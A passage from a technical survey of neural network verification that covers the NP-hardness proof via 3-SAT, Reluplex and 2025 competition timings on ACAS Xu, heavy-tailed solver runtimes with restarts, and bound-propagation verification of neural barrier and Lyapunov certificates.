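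The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Each variable becomes an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not X" becomes 1 − x. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three values in a clause, one ReLU neuron is enough to compute

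1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results, and the query asks whether the sum can be 3, the number of clauses. The inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) give 3, so the formula is satisfiable. With (0, 1, 0, 0) the third clause fails and the sum is 2.

The difficulty is that a network accepts fractions as inputs. If every input is ½, the three values in any clause add up to 1.5 and every clause gives 1, so every formula looks satisfiable. To exclude fractions, Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. At x = ½ the result is 0, which passes, so the original construction fails. Sälzer and Lange replace this expression with

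max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. With this change, the query has a solution exactly when the formula does.

Unless P equals NP, no solver can answer every query of this kind in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also show that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. A solver can then try every combination of active and inactive neurons, of which there are at most 2ⁿ for n neurons, and solve one linear program for each.

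The theorem doesn't establish how often hard queries occur, or whether trained networks produce them. Verification tools can sometimes solve even networks made from 3-SAT formulas. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results on 100 such networks, built from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Three tools solved all 100. Two others, PyRAT and nnenum, proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, although both did well on ACAS Xu. Formulas with 100 variables are small by the standards of dedicated 3-SAT solvers, so these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

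### Ten properties, ten days

The table gives results for the ten properties, φ₁ to φ₁₀. Katz and colleagues list total times and splits, and dividing these totals gives the averages in the last three columns.

| Property | Outcome | Total time (s) | Time per network (s) | Splits per network | Time per split (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 9,622 | 37,131 | 0.26 |
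| φ₂ | 35 SAT | 82,419 | 2,355 | 8,129 | 0.29 |
| φ₂ | 1 UNSAT | 463 | 463 | 88,388 | 0.005 |
| φ₃ | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 | 670 | 1,240 | 0.54 |
| φ₄ | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 | 297 | 570 | 0.52 |
| φ₅ | 1 UNSAT | 19,355 | 19,355 | 58,914 | 0.33 |
| φ₆ | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 | 180,288 | 548,496 | 0.33 |
| φ₇ | 1 timeout | – | – | – | – |
| φ₈ | 1 SAT | 40,102 | 40,102 | 116,697 | 0.34 |
| φ₉ | 1 UNSAT | 99,634 | 99,634 | 227,002 | 0.44 |
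| φ₁₀ | 1 UNSAT | 19,944 | 19,944 | 88,520 | 0.23 |

Reluplex solved 166 of the 171 instances, proving 130 and finding violations in 36. Solving those 166 took just over ten days in total. Five of these instances, the single-network properties φ₅, φ₆, φ₈, φ₉ and φ₁₀, took 41 percent of that time, while the 84 instances of φ₃ and φ₄, half of those solved, took less than 5 percent.

These totals leave out the timeouts. The table doesn't list a time limit, but φ₆ finished after 50 hours. If the five unfinished runs each ran for at least that long, together they used at least 250 hours, more than the 244 hours for all the solved instances.

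Because the architecture is fixed, the table also separates the effect of the number of splits on running time from the effect of the time per split. Apart from one row, the time per split stays between 0.23 and 0.54 seconds, a factor of less than 2.5, while the number of splits per network varies by a factor of more than 900. So nearly all of the difference in solving time comes from the number of splits. The exception is the single UNSAT result for φ₂, where Reluplex apparently made about 190 splits a second instead of two to four. Katz and colleagues don't comment on it, and it may be a misprint.

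*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026. The algorithm speeds up each subproblem in principle but does not change the number of splits.

Even the hardest solved queries stayed far from the theoretical worst case. The search for φ₆ reached a depth of 50 nested splits. A complete tree of that depth would have about 10¹⁵ branches, but Reluplex needed only roughly half a million splits. The deepest search, for φ₈, reached 69 levels, less than a quarter of the 300 neurons.

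### Same network, different region

Most rows in the table pair a property with a particular set of networks, so they don't show how much each affects solving time. The results for φ₁ are some evidence that the weights matter. The property and the region are the same for all 45 networks, yet Reluplex solved 41 in an average of 2.7 hours and timed out on the other four. The totals don't show how much the solving time varied among the 41.

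Katz and colleagues also tested how the region affects solving time for a single network. For several input points, they asked whether the advisory stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. Around one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for δ = 0.025, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. Making the region ten times wider therefore made the proof about 2,400 times slower. A wider region lets each neuron's input vary more, so more neurons can be unstable.

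Solving time also depends on where the region is. For δ = 0.1, the proof around another point took 863 seconds, a seventeenth as long. For δ = 0.025, the proof took 609 seconds around a point where the advisory changes within a distance of 0.05, but 53, 57 and 221 seconds around three other points. The margin model from the car study would predict this, since the property is close to failing around the point with the 609-second proof.

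Region size alone doesn't explain why solving times differ among the ten properties. The regions for φ₅ and φ₄ both cover a narrow range of distances and angles, but φ₅ took 65 times as long on its one network as φ₄ did on average.

### The same networks in 2025

ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark. The 2025 competition used 186 instances, checking φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The tools α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all of them.

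The next table compares Reluplex with nnenum on the six single-network properties. The last six instances in the competition's list are assumed to be φ₅ to φ₁₀ in order, which fits all five answers that Reluplex gave. The times for nnenum exclude its 0.9-second start-up.

| Property | Answer | Reluplex, 2017 (s) | nnenum, 2025 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₅ | UNSAT | 19,355 | 1.0 |
| φ₆ | UNSAT | 180,288 | 3.8 |
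| φ₇ | SAT | timeout | 31.8 |
| φ₈ | SAT | 40,102 | 0.3 |
| φ₉ | UNSAT | 99,634 | 2.0 |
| φ₁₀ | UNSAT | 19,944 | 0.6 |

For the five properties that both tools solved, the total solving time fell from about 100 hours to less than 8 seconds, a factor of about 47,000. Some of the gain comes from hardware. The machine that ran nnenum had 64 virtual processors, which could explain a factor of at most 64. Some of the remaining factor of more than 700 is due to faster processors, and most of it is probably due to better algorithms.

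One important improvement is in the bounds. Reluplex derives bounds from one equation at a time, using the ranges of the variables in it, so it loses track of how those variables are related. Newer tools carry linear bounds through the network. For an unstable neuron whose input lies between l and u, the output is never above the straight line

f ≤ u(b − l) / (u − l).

In the two-neuron example, l is −1 and u is 1, which gives f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so the verifier can answer the query without any split. The earlier bound was 2 because it allowed x to be 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other.

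Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools overall now combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound, which splits a subproblem only when its bounds are too loose to decide it. On ACAS Xu, the graphics processor doesn't seem essential, since nnenum ran without one. It starts with quickly computed enclosures of the network's possible outputs and uses more exact ones where necessary.

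Several tools can split the input region instead of the neurons. PyRAT does this on small networks, and CORA splits both. Splitting the input suits ACAS Xu, which has 300 neurons but only five inputs. Halving the range of one input can fix many neurons at once, while splitting a neuron directly fixes only that neuron.

Violations have also become much easier to find. Reluplex needed an average of 39 minutes to find each violation of φ₂. In 2025, α,β-CROWN took about 0.4 seconds on most SAT instances, excluding 6 seconds of start-up time. It took the same time on φ₇, where Reluplex had timed out. Its initial search by gradient descent probably explains these times. UNSAT answers mostly took 1.4 to 2.7 seconds. Because false properties are often easy to expose, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, consider properties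 that are true but hard to prove a more informative test of a verifier.

The competition results don't show how much each of these changes contributed, because the tools differ in many ways at once. For proofs, better bounds and better choices of where to split are probably the main reasons, since both reduce the number of subproblems.

Unlike the 2017 totals, the results include a separate time for each network. Excluding start-up, PyRAT took 3.8 seconds to check property φ₁ on one network and 70 seconds on another of the same size, an 18-fold difference. On most of the 45 networks, nnenum finished in under 2.5 seconds, but it took about 61 seconds on two. Those two times are so similar that an internal time limit may be responsible. Neither network was unusually hard for α,β-CROWN, which took about 2.3 seconds on each.

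## Heavy-tailed search times on a single problem

The collision-avoidance networks took very different times to verify even though they were all the same size. A solver can also take very different times on the same problem. Many solvers have to choose between options that look equally good, such as variables to split on, and if they choose at random, each run takes a different path. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran such solvers thousands of times on single problems. On one puzzle, half the runs backtracked (undid a choice and tried another) at most once, while one run in 200 was still going after 100,000 backtracks.

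The solvers pick a variable, try a value and back up when it fails, much as Reluplex does when it splits on a neuron, although none of these problems involves a neural network.

### One puzzle, 10,000 runs

The puzzle is the quasigroup completion problem, which is NP-complete. The solver must complete a partly filled square grid so that every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The grid in this experiment had 11 rows and 11 symbols, with 30 percent of its cells filled in, leaving about 85 open.

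The solver fills one cell at a time, choosing at random among the options with the best heuristic score. It keeps track of what it has already tried, so it never searches the same part of the search space twice and would eventually finish. The random choices affect only how long the search takes.

Over 10,000 runs, the median quickly settled at one backtrack, but the mean never settled. The slowest 0.5 percent of runs add at least 0.005 × 100,000 = 500 backtracks to the mean, and a single longer run can shift it again. On a school timetabling problem, which was even more extreme, the solver finished within 1,000 backtracks in 80 percent of runs but had found no answer after a million in 5 percent.

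Only the random seed changed between these runs, so all of the spread is seed variation. Most published timings come from one run on each of many problems, so their spread also includes instance variation, meaning that some problems are harder than others. The two are easy to confuse. In the 1990s, researchers found a few graph-colouring and satisfiability problems that took far longer to solve than others of the same kind. *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (Gomes, Fernández and colleagues, 2005) recounts that renaming the variables often made these problems easy, because the problems were ordinary and the solver had made unlucky choices on them.

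Repeating a slow query with other seeds is therefore a useful test. If most of the repeats are fast, the first run was unlucky. If they are all slow, the query is hard for that solver.

### Tails that follow a power law

Gomes and colleagues modelled the long runs with a power law. The probability that a run needs more than x backtracks is roughly

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

for large x, where C and α are constants. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if α is below 2. The variance is then infinite, and if α is 1 or less, so is the mean. They estimated α from the longest 30 percent or so of the runs on each problem, with a correction for runs that they had stopped, usually at a million backtracks. The last column below follows from α, since making x ten times larger multiplies the probability by 10^(−α).

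| Problem | α | Share of long runs that last at least ten times longer still |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 11 rows, 30% filled | 0.466 | 34% |
| Puzzle, 15 rows, 30% filled | 0.319 | 48% |
| Puzzle, 15 rows, 40% filled | 0.153 | 70% |
| Puzzle, 30 rows, 55% filled | 0.392 | 41% |
| School timetabling | 0.219 | 60% |
| Package delivery, solver Satz | 0.360 | 44% |
| Package delivery, solver Relsat | 0.670 | 21% |
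| Register allocation | 0.102 | 79% |

All eight values are below 1, which is consistent with an infinite mean. The two package-delivery rows show that the tail depends on the solver as well as the problem. Relsat, which analyses why a branch failed and uses the result to avoid similar failures, has a lighter tail than Satz. Some easy problems had no heavy tail. A local search method, which starts with a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time, also had no heavy tail on the delivery problem.

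### A model with two numbers

A simple model produces this kind of tail. Suppose that a search takes one unit of time if it succeeds at once. Otherwise it has to go deeper, and at every level it needs a further level with probability p. Each further level multiplies the total time by b. A search that goes n levels deep takes time b^n, and the probability of going at least that deep is p^n. So

P(T ≥ b^n) = p^n.

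Now write t = b^n, which means n = ln t / ln b. Substituting this for n gives

P(T ≥ t) = t^(−a), with a = ln(1/p) / ln b.

Between the powers of b, the formula is correct to within a factor of p. The probability of stopping at exactly n levels is (1 − p)p^n, so the mean time is

(1 − p) · (1 + pb + (pb)² + (pb)³ + …).

The mean is (1 − p)/(1 − pb) if pb is less than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table shows how much each depth adds to the mean in two cases.

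| Levels | Time, p = 1/2, b = 3 | Added to the mean | Time, p = 1/4, b = 2 | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.13 | 4 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.69 | 8 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 28.8 | 1,024 | 0.0007 |

With p = 1/2 and b = 3, the exponent a is about 0.63. Each level is half as likely to be reached as the one before, but a search that reaches it takes three times as long, so each level adds more to the mean than the last. Among about a thousand runs, one will typically go ten levels deep and add at least 58 to the sample mean. Among a million, one will typically go 20 levels deep and add at least 3,300. This is why the mean in the puzzle experiment kept moving.

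With p = 1/4 and b = 2, the exponent is 2 and the mean is only 1.5. The variance is still infinite, but only just, because each level adds 0.75 to the mean of T².

No real search has an infinite mean, because the search space is finite. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their tails as truncated. The mean still depends mostly on the depth limit. In the first case of the model, it is about 6,650 when the search can go at most 20 levels deep and about 383,500 when it can go 30. The median is at most 3 in both.

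A time limit truncates the tail in the same way. If we record each unfinished run as taking the full time limit, making the limit nine times longer raises the mean by a factor of about 2.25, even with the same solver and problem.

Chen, Gomes and Selman (2001), in *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search*, had already analysed heavy tails in abstract search trees. In the 2005 study, Gomes and colleagues tested the idea by generating random constraint problems and running a simple backtracking solver on each at least 10,000 times, without a cutoff. They recorded the depth of every dead-end subtree, a part of the search tree that contains no solution. On problems with few constraints, the probability of a dead-end subtree fell exponentially with its depth, while the work needed to search it grew exponentially.

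For one problem, their fitted curves correspond to p = 0.66 and b = 4.8. The model predicts an exponent of 0.26, and the exponent measured from the running times was 0.27. For another, p = 0.54 and b = 4.0, and the predicted and measured exponents were both 0.44. When the problems had more constraints, the depths no longer followed this pattern and the heavy tails disappeared. Every run was then long, which made the solver more predictable but typically slower.

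### Early mistakes and backdoors

Dead-end subtrees come from wrong choices. If the solver puts a wrong symbol in one of the first cells of the puzzle, the puzzle can no longer be completed, but the contradiction may only show up many cells later. The solver then backtracks through the possible values of the later cells and returns to the first mistake only when it has exhausted them all. A mistake near the end would take only a few backtracks to undo. A good heuristic makes early mistakes rare, but the time needed to undo one grows exponentially with the number of cells still open, so early mistakes can still account for most of the mean search time.

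Some variables matter much more than others. In *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003), Williams, Gomes and Selman defined a backdoor as a set of variables that, once given the right values, lets a fast simplification procedure find a solution without further search. They measured backdoors in five practical problems. A version of the package-delivery problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12, which can take just 4,096 combinations of true and false values. The largest of the five backdoors had 53 variables out of 8,704.

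A run finishes almost immediately if it happens to split on the backdoor variables first and gives them the right values. If it starts with other variables, it may search an enormous number of their combinations, none of which can correct a wrong value in the backdoor. Williams and colleagues proved that the distribution of search times has a tail at least as heavy as a power law if the backdoor is small enough and the heuristic has a constant chance of picking a backdoor variable.

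ReLU networks may have something similar. In the collision-avoidance networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons often determined whether the rest were active or inactive. But that is still about 30 neurons, with up to a billion combinations of active and inactive states.

### Restarts

If most runs are short and a few are extremely long, the solver should use a restart strategy, which stops each run after c backtracks and starts a new one with a different seed. Let q be the probability that a single run needs more than c backtracks. The probability that the whole procedure needs more than s backtracks is then at most q^k, where k is s/c rounded down. This bound falls exponentially with s, so restarting removes the heavy tail.

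The mean is also easy to work out. An attempt costs the smaller of T and c, and the solver needs 1/P(T ≤ c) attempts on average, so

mean total time = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

In the model with p = 1/2 and b = 3, restarting after one unit of time reduces the mean from infinity to 2. With p = 1/4 and b = 2, it reduces the mean only from 1.5 to 1.33.

On a puzzle with 20 rows and 5 percent of its cells filled in, about 70 percent of ordinary runs had failed after 300 backtracks. With a restart every four backtracks, the failure rate was about 0.01 percent. Three hundred backtracks allow 75 attempts, so a 12 percent chance of success per attempt is enough to produce that failure rate.

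The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. These are the results for the package-delivery problem with Satz:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Attempts that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At a cutoff of 16, more than 99 percent of attempts fail, but each is so short that this cutoff gives the lowest total. Someone who knows the full distribution can calculate the best fixed cutoff. *Bayes DistNet* (Tuero and Buro, 2021) trained a neural network to predict the distribution for new problems, partly to make this calculation possible. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) proved that restarts also help with long-tailed distributions that fall faster than a power law.

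Restarts address only the variation between seeds. Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail in one planning problem about stacking blocks, and randomisation with restarts reduced the time only from 30 minutes to 23. Addressing the variation between instances requires changing the problem or the solver's reasoning, for example by using a smaller region, tighter bounds or a controller with a wider margin.

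Another remedy is to rewrite equivalent queries into one standard form before solving them, as *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes. This removes some of the variation between versions of the same query, though the standard form could be slow to solve. Running several solvers at once can help with both kinds of variation.

### Why UNSAT queries benefit less

A restart gives the solver another chance to find a solution. An UNSAT query has no solution, so the solver must rule out the whole search space whatever its seed. In dReal, a lucky order of taking boxes from the stack can therefore speed up a SAT query but not an UNSAT one.

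Backdoors differ in the same way between SAT and UNSAT problems. For UNSAT problems, Williams and colleagues define a strong backdoor as a set of variables for which the simplification procedure settles the problem under every combination of values. If the backdoor has 12 true-or-false variables, a lucky SAT run checks only one combination, while an UNSAT proof has to cover all 4,096, though it can sometimes rule out many at once.

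Consistent with this, Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail on any unsolvable problem they tried. For the two unsolvable puzzles whose results they plotted, the best fits were a normal distribution and a gamma distribution, both of which have thin tails. Restarts don't help on such problems. If every proof takes between 900 and 1,100 backtracks, a cutoff below 900 means the solver never finishes, and one above 1,100 has no effect.

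Luck still matters somewhat, because the choice of splits affects the size of the proof. If the first split is on an irrelevant neuron, the solver may have to do the same work in both branches. Five such splits at the top of the tree could make the proof 32 times longer. A restart can avoid a bad start, but the cutoff has to be long enough for a complete proof.

Solvers can also keep some of their work when they restart. A clause-learning solver records the combination of choices behind each dead end as a new constraint, so it never tries that combination again. NeuralSAT, one of the tools that solved every collision-avoidance instance in 2025, does this for neural networks. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tested it with up to three restarts, each after 300 branches or 50 seconds. Restarts reduced the median number of search iterations by 11 percent and the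 median number of decisions by 9 percent. These gains are small next to those on the delivery problem, though a median wouldn't show the effect on the slowest runs.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such constraints across queries on the same network. This is valid if the later query covers a smaller region or requires a stricter violation, since a combination that was impossible before remains impossible.

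Learned constraints can also make a search slower. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) took 53 problems, 34 of them unsatisfiable, and recorded every constraint that the solver Glucose learned while solving each one. Glucose was then run on 5,000 versions of each problem, each with a random 1 percent of those constraints added. The added constraints all followed from the original problem, so every version was logically equivalent to it. Glucose had solved every original within 95 minutes, but some of the versions took more than ten days. The mean time increased for 12 of the 19 satisfiable problems and 9 of the 34 unsatisfiable ones.

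The distribution of times had several peaks, and a mixture of Weibull distributions described it well. A Weibull distribution can have a long tail, but its mean and variance are always finite. Since Glucose restarts regularly, the result shows that restarts don't eliminate all extreme runs in a modern solver.

### Evidence from SMT solvers and network verifiers

No study appears to have fitted a distribution to repeated runs of an SMT solver or a network verifier on one query. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) comes closest. It took queries from software verification and a solver competition, shuffled the order of their conditions without changing their meaning, and timed the solvers Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 shuffled versions. It describes the underlying distribution as unknown, often with very long tails.

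Evans and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for queries that finished in every version, rather than fitting a curve. Queries that took longer on average also varied more, even relative to their mean. In some cases, one order took almost no time while the original took nearly 16 minutes. On a set of difficult queries from program checking, Z3 finished only 43 percent of the versions within the time limit, and Evans and colleagues classed 29 percent of the queries as unstable.

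These figures can't establish whether the tail is a power law. If the tail followed a power law with an exponent below 2, the true standard deviation would be infinite, and the coefficient would tend to grow with the number of versions tested. The time limit cut off the slowest runs, which would be the best evidence. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests 100 equivalent versions of each program verification query with a 60-second limit and reports how many time out.

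*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) plots how long several tools took on a set of neural network verification benchmarks. The tools returned correct answers throughout the 900 seconds allowed, and more than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts. But the plot combines different tools and different problems, so it mainly shows how times vary between problems.

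"Heavy tail" is therefore an analogy when applied to controller verification. It is plausible for SAT queries because the searches are similar enough, but proving safety requires UNSAT answers, where the evidence for power laws is weakest. The branch-and-prune procedure described earlier also makes no random choices, so repeating a query unchanged would take about the same time.

The 30 runs per controller in the car study each used a different candidate function W, so any spread behind the slow results at 300 and 500 neurons would come from differences between related queries. Restarting with a new W could still help, because a proof with any suitable W is enough. If 29 candidates in 30 took 10 seconds and the other took about 11,100, as in the earlier example, giving up after 20 seconds and generating a new W would reduce the mean query time from 380 seconds to about 11.

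## Neural barrier and Lyapunov functions: SMT solving against bound propagation

In the car study, the certificate was a quadratic function and only the controller was a network. Some systems have no certificate that simple. For Darboux, a standard test system with two state variables, a common optimisation method reportedly finds no polynomial barrier certificate of degree below six. A neural network can represent more complicated shapes, so tools such as Fossil train one to serve as the certificate.

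A neural certificate can be much harder to verify than a larger neural controller. dReal took under a minute to answer a query about a car controller with 1,000 hidden neurons, but more than ten minutes to verify a certificate with 128. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues report the certificate result in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, and their own verifier checked the same network in 1.66 seconds.

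### Multiplying a gradient by the dynamics

A certificate with one hidden layer of tanh neurons has the form

B(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢ · x + cᵢ),

up to a constant, and its rate of change along a trajectory is

∇B(x) · f(x) = Σ aᵢ (1 − tanh²(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)) (wᵢ · f(x)).

Each neuron contributes its slope multiplied by the dynamics, and both factors depend on the state. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, each component of the gradient is a sum over 64 × 64 = 4,096 paths, and each path multiplies two slopes. With layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, there are about 4.2 million paths with three slopes each. If the controller is also a network, it appears inside the dynamics f.

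Interval arithmetic bounds such products loosely because it ignores how the factors depend on each other. For example, if p = x and q = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, both factors range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic bounds their product by 1. But the product never exceeds ¼, because q is small whenever p is large. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024) points out this weakness in earlier bound-propagation methods, which computed linear bounds for the network but used interval arithmetic to multiply its gradient by the dynamics.

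McCormick bounds replace a product by straight-line functions of its factors. If p lies between l and u, and q lies between m and v, then

pq ≤ uq + mp − um
pq ≤ lq + vp − lv.

The first bound exceeds the product by (u − p)(q − m), which is never negative, and the second by (p − l)(v − q). In the example, the two bounds are 1 − x and x, and their average is ½ everywhere.

The advantage grows as the region shrinks. On the range from 0 to 0.1, the interval bound can be off by 0.1, but the average of the two McCormick bounds is off by at most 0.005. The McCormick error shrinks with the square of the width, as with the derivative-based bounds. In two dimensions, a margin 100 times smaller therefore requires 100 times as many boxes per unit area, instead of the 10,000 times as many required with interval bounds.

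### From single neurons to one linear bound

Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions, a variant in which no controller is fixed in advance. The sign convention is the opposite of the one used so far, with B ≥ 0 on the safe side. At every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted control u must satisfy

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant, set to 1 in their experiments. The last term allows B to fall while it is large, but not once it reaches zero. A controller that always picks such a u keeps the system on the safe side.

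The verifier divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. (The simplex method in Reluplex is unrelated.) On each one it works as follows:

1. Enclose each neuron's tanh between two straight lines over the range of its input, and pass these bounds forward to get linear bounds on B.
2. Enclose each neuron's slope, 1 − tanh², between two lines as well.
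3. Multiply the slopes and weights together layer by layer, from the output back to the input, using McCormick bounds for every product. This gives linear bounds on each component of the gradient.
4. Replace the dynamics by a linear approximation around the centre of the simplex, plus a guaranteed bound on the error.
5. Multiply the gradient bounds by the dynamics, again with McCormick bounds. For each control input, use whichever end of its permitted range helps more.

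The result is a linear function that lies below the left side of the condition. A linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner, so the verifier only has to check the corners. If the smallest value is zero or more, the condition holds on the whole simplex. The verifier can also accept a simplex of safe states where B is negative throughout, because the condition does not apply there. A matching upper bound can prove that the condition fails at some state. If neither bound is conclusive, the verifier splits the simplex across its longest edge and tries both halves.

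Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices over boxes because the condition usually couples several state variables, which makes cuts along the axes less effective. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once.

### Six certificates

They tested the method on six systems and ran dReal on the same trained networks where it could handle the problem. The time per region in the table below is the total time divided by the number of regions.

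| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Bound propagation (s) | Regions | Time per region (ms) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2, with exponential and sine terms | 2 | 64, 64 | 1.66 | 1,432 | 1.2 | 635 |
| Barrier 3, an oscillator with two obstacles | 2 | 64, 64 | 5.83 | 3,554 | 1.6 | 1,820 |
| Barrier 4, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 64, 64 | 25.37 | 25,446 | 1.0 | timeout |
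| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 144.68 | 9,142 | 15.8 | timeout |
| 2D-Control, with two control inputs | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 | 4,608 | 1.3 | – |
| Cart-pole, with one control input | 4 | 64, 64 | 2,146.84 | 3,026,098 | 0.7 | – |

Bound propagation was about 380 times faster than dReal on Barrier 2 and 310 times faster on Barrier 3. The comparison with dReal excludes the two systems with control inputs. All runs used one older desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700K processor, 16 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GTX 1060 graphics card. Vertovec and colleagues don't state dReal's time limit, but it was presumably more than the 1,820 seconds dReal took to finish Barrier 3.

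The two factors in running time are listed separately in the table. The Darboux network has about 15 times as many weights and biases as the Barrier 2 and Barrier 3 networks, and each region took 10 to 14 times as long. The number of paths through the network grew a thousandfold, but working backwards layer by layer avoids listing them, so the time per region grew roughly in line with the size of the network.

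The number of regions depends much more on the number of state variables. The cart-pole certificate has the same hidden layers as the one for Barrier 2, yet it needed about 2,100 times as many regions. If each system's regions were spread evenly, there would be between 29 and 96 pieces along each axis. The cart-pole would have 42 pieces along each of its four axes, and Barrier 2 would have 38 along each of its two. At 42 pieces per axis, a system with six state variables would need about 5.5 billion regions, which would take roughly six weeks on the same machine. This is only a rough extrapolation, because refinement is far from even.

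On Darboux, most of the small triangles lie where B or the left side of the barrier condition is close to zero, and the triangles elsewhere stay large. The margin model predicts the small triangles where the left side is close to zero. Those where B is close to zero arise because the condition stops applying once B turns negative, so the verifier has to locate that boundary accurately wherever the condition fails just beyond it.

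The speed-up over dReal has at least two causes, tighter bounds and the graphics processor, and the experiments don't separate their effects. Each system also has only one trained network, so another training run could give quite different times. The networks are certificates, and none of the six systems contains a neural controller. The method could handle one, since it can bound dynamics given by a neural network.

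One formula in the appendix also looks wrong as printed. For a neuron whose input range includes zero, it uses the tangent at the left end of the range as the lower bound on tanh. On the range from −0.1 to 1, this line reaches 0.99 at the right end, where tanh is 0.76, so it is not a lower bound. The error is small on small regions, but even a small error can invalidate a proof. The released software may use a different line.

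Better bounds on the gradient may still greatly reduce verification time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, argue that current linear bounds are too conservative for activation functions like tanh, and they compute tighter ones from the function's known shape.

### Lyapunov functions and α,β-CROWN

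A barrier function shows that a system avoids unsafe states. To show that the system settles at an equilibrium, we can use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and always decreasing along trajectories, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of states from which the system is certain to reach it.

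The verifier α,β-CROWN can check both kinds of certificate. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, it represents the whole condition, including the controller, the dynamics and the certificate, as one graph of elementary operations. To bound a gradient, it adds nodes that compute the gradient by the chain rule, then bounds them like any others. One pass of bound propagation takes about as much computation as a gradient during training, and the verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

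If the system moves in discrete steps, x → F(x), the gradient isn't needed at all. The Lyapunov condition becomes

V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a small positive number. The verifier evaluates the certificate network twice and compares the results.

A Lyapunov function only has to decrease inside a level set such as V(x) < ρ, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. Requiring a decrease over a whole box around the level set would often reject a valid certificate. Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove, at every state in the box, that

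V decreases, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The verifier can discard a small box as soon as its bounds prove either part. A further condition ensures that trajectories starting inside the level set can't leave through the sides of the box.

The number of boxes also depends on which variable the verifier splits. The simplest rule is to split the longest side. A second rule splits the variable that most changes the linear bound the verifier has just computed, measured across the box. Suppose the bound is 10x₁ + x₂, on a box 0.2 wide in x₁ and 1 wide in x₂. The bound changes by 2 across x₁ and by 1 across x₂, so the second rule splits x₁ even though that side is shorter. Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule but note that it doesn't always help.

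Proving stronger properties requires searching over more variables. To prove that a controller tolerates disturbances, the verifier has to search over every combination of state and disturbance. Contraction, the property that nearby trajectories draw closer together, concerns pairs of states and so doubles the number of variables, from four to eight for a system with four state variables.

### Why the equilibrium is hard

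Near an equilibrium, the margin of a Lyapunov condition shrinks to zero. The earlier one-neuron system x' = x/2 − tanh(x), with V(x) = x², shows the effect. The rate of change of V is

x² − 2x tanh(x),

which is close to −x² for small x. At x = 0.01 it is only −0.0001.

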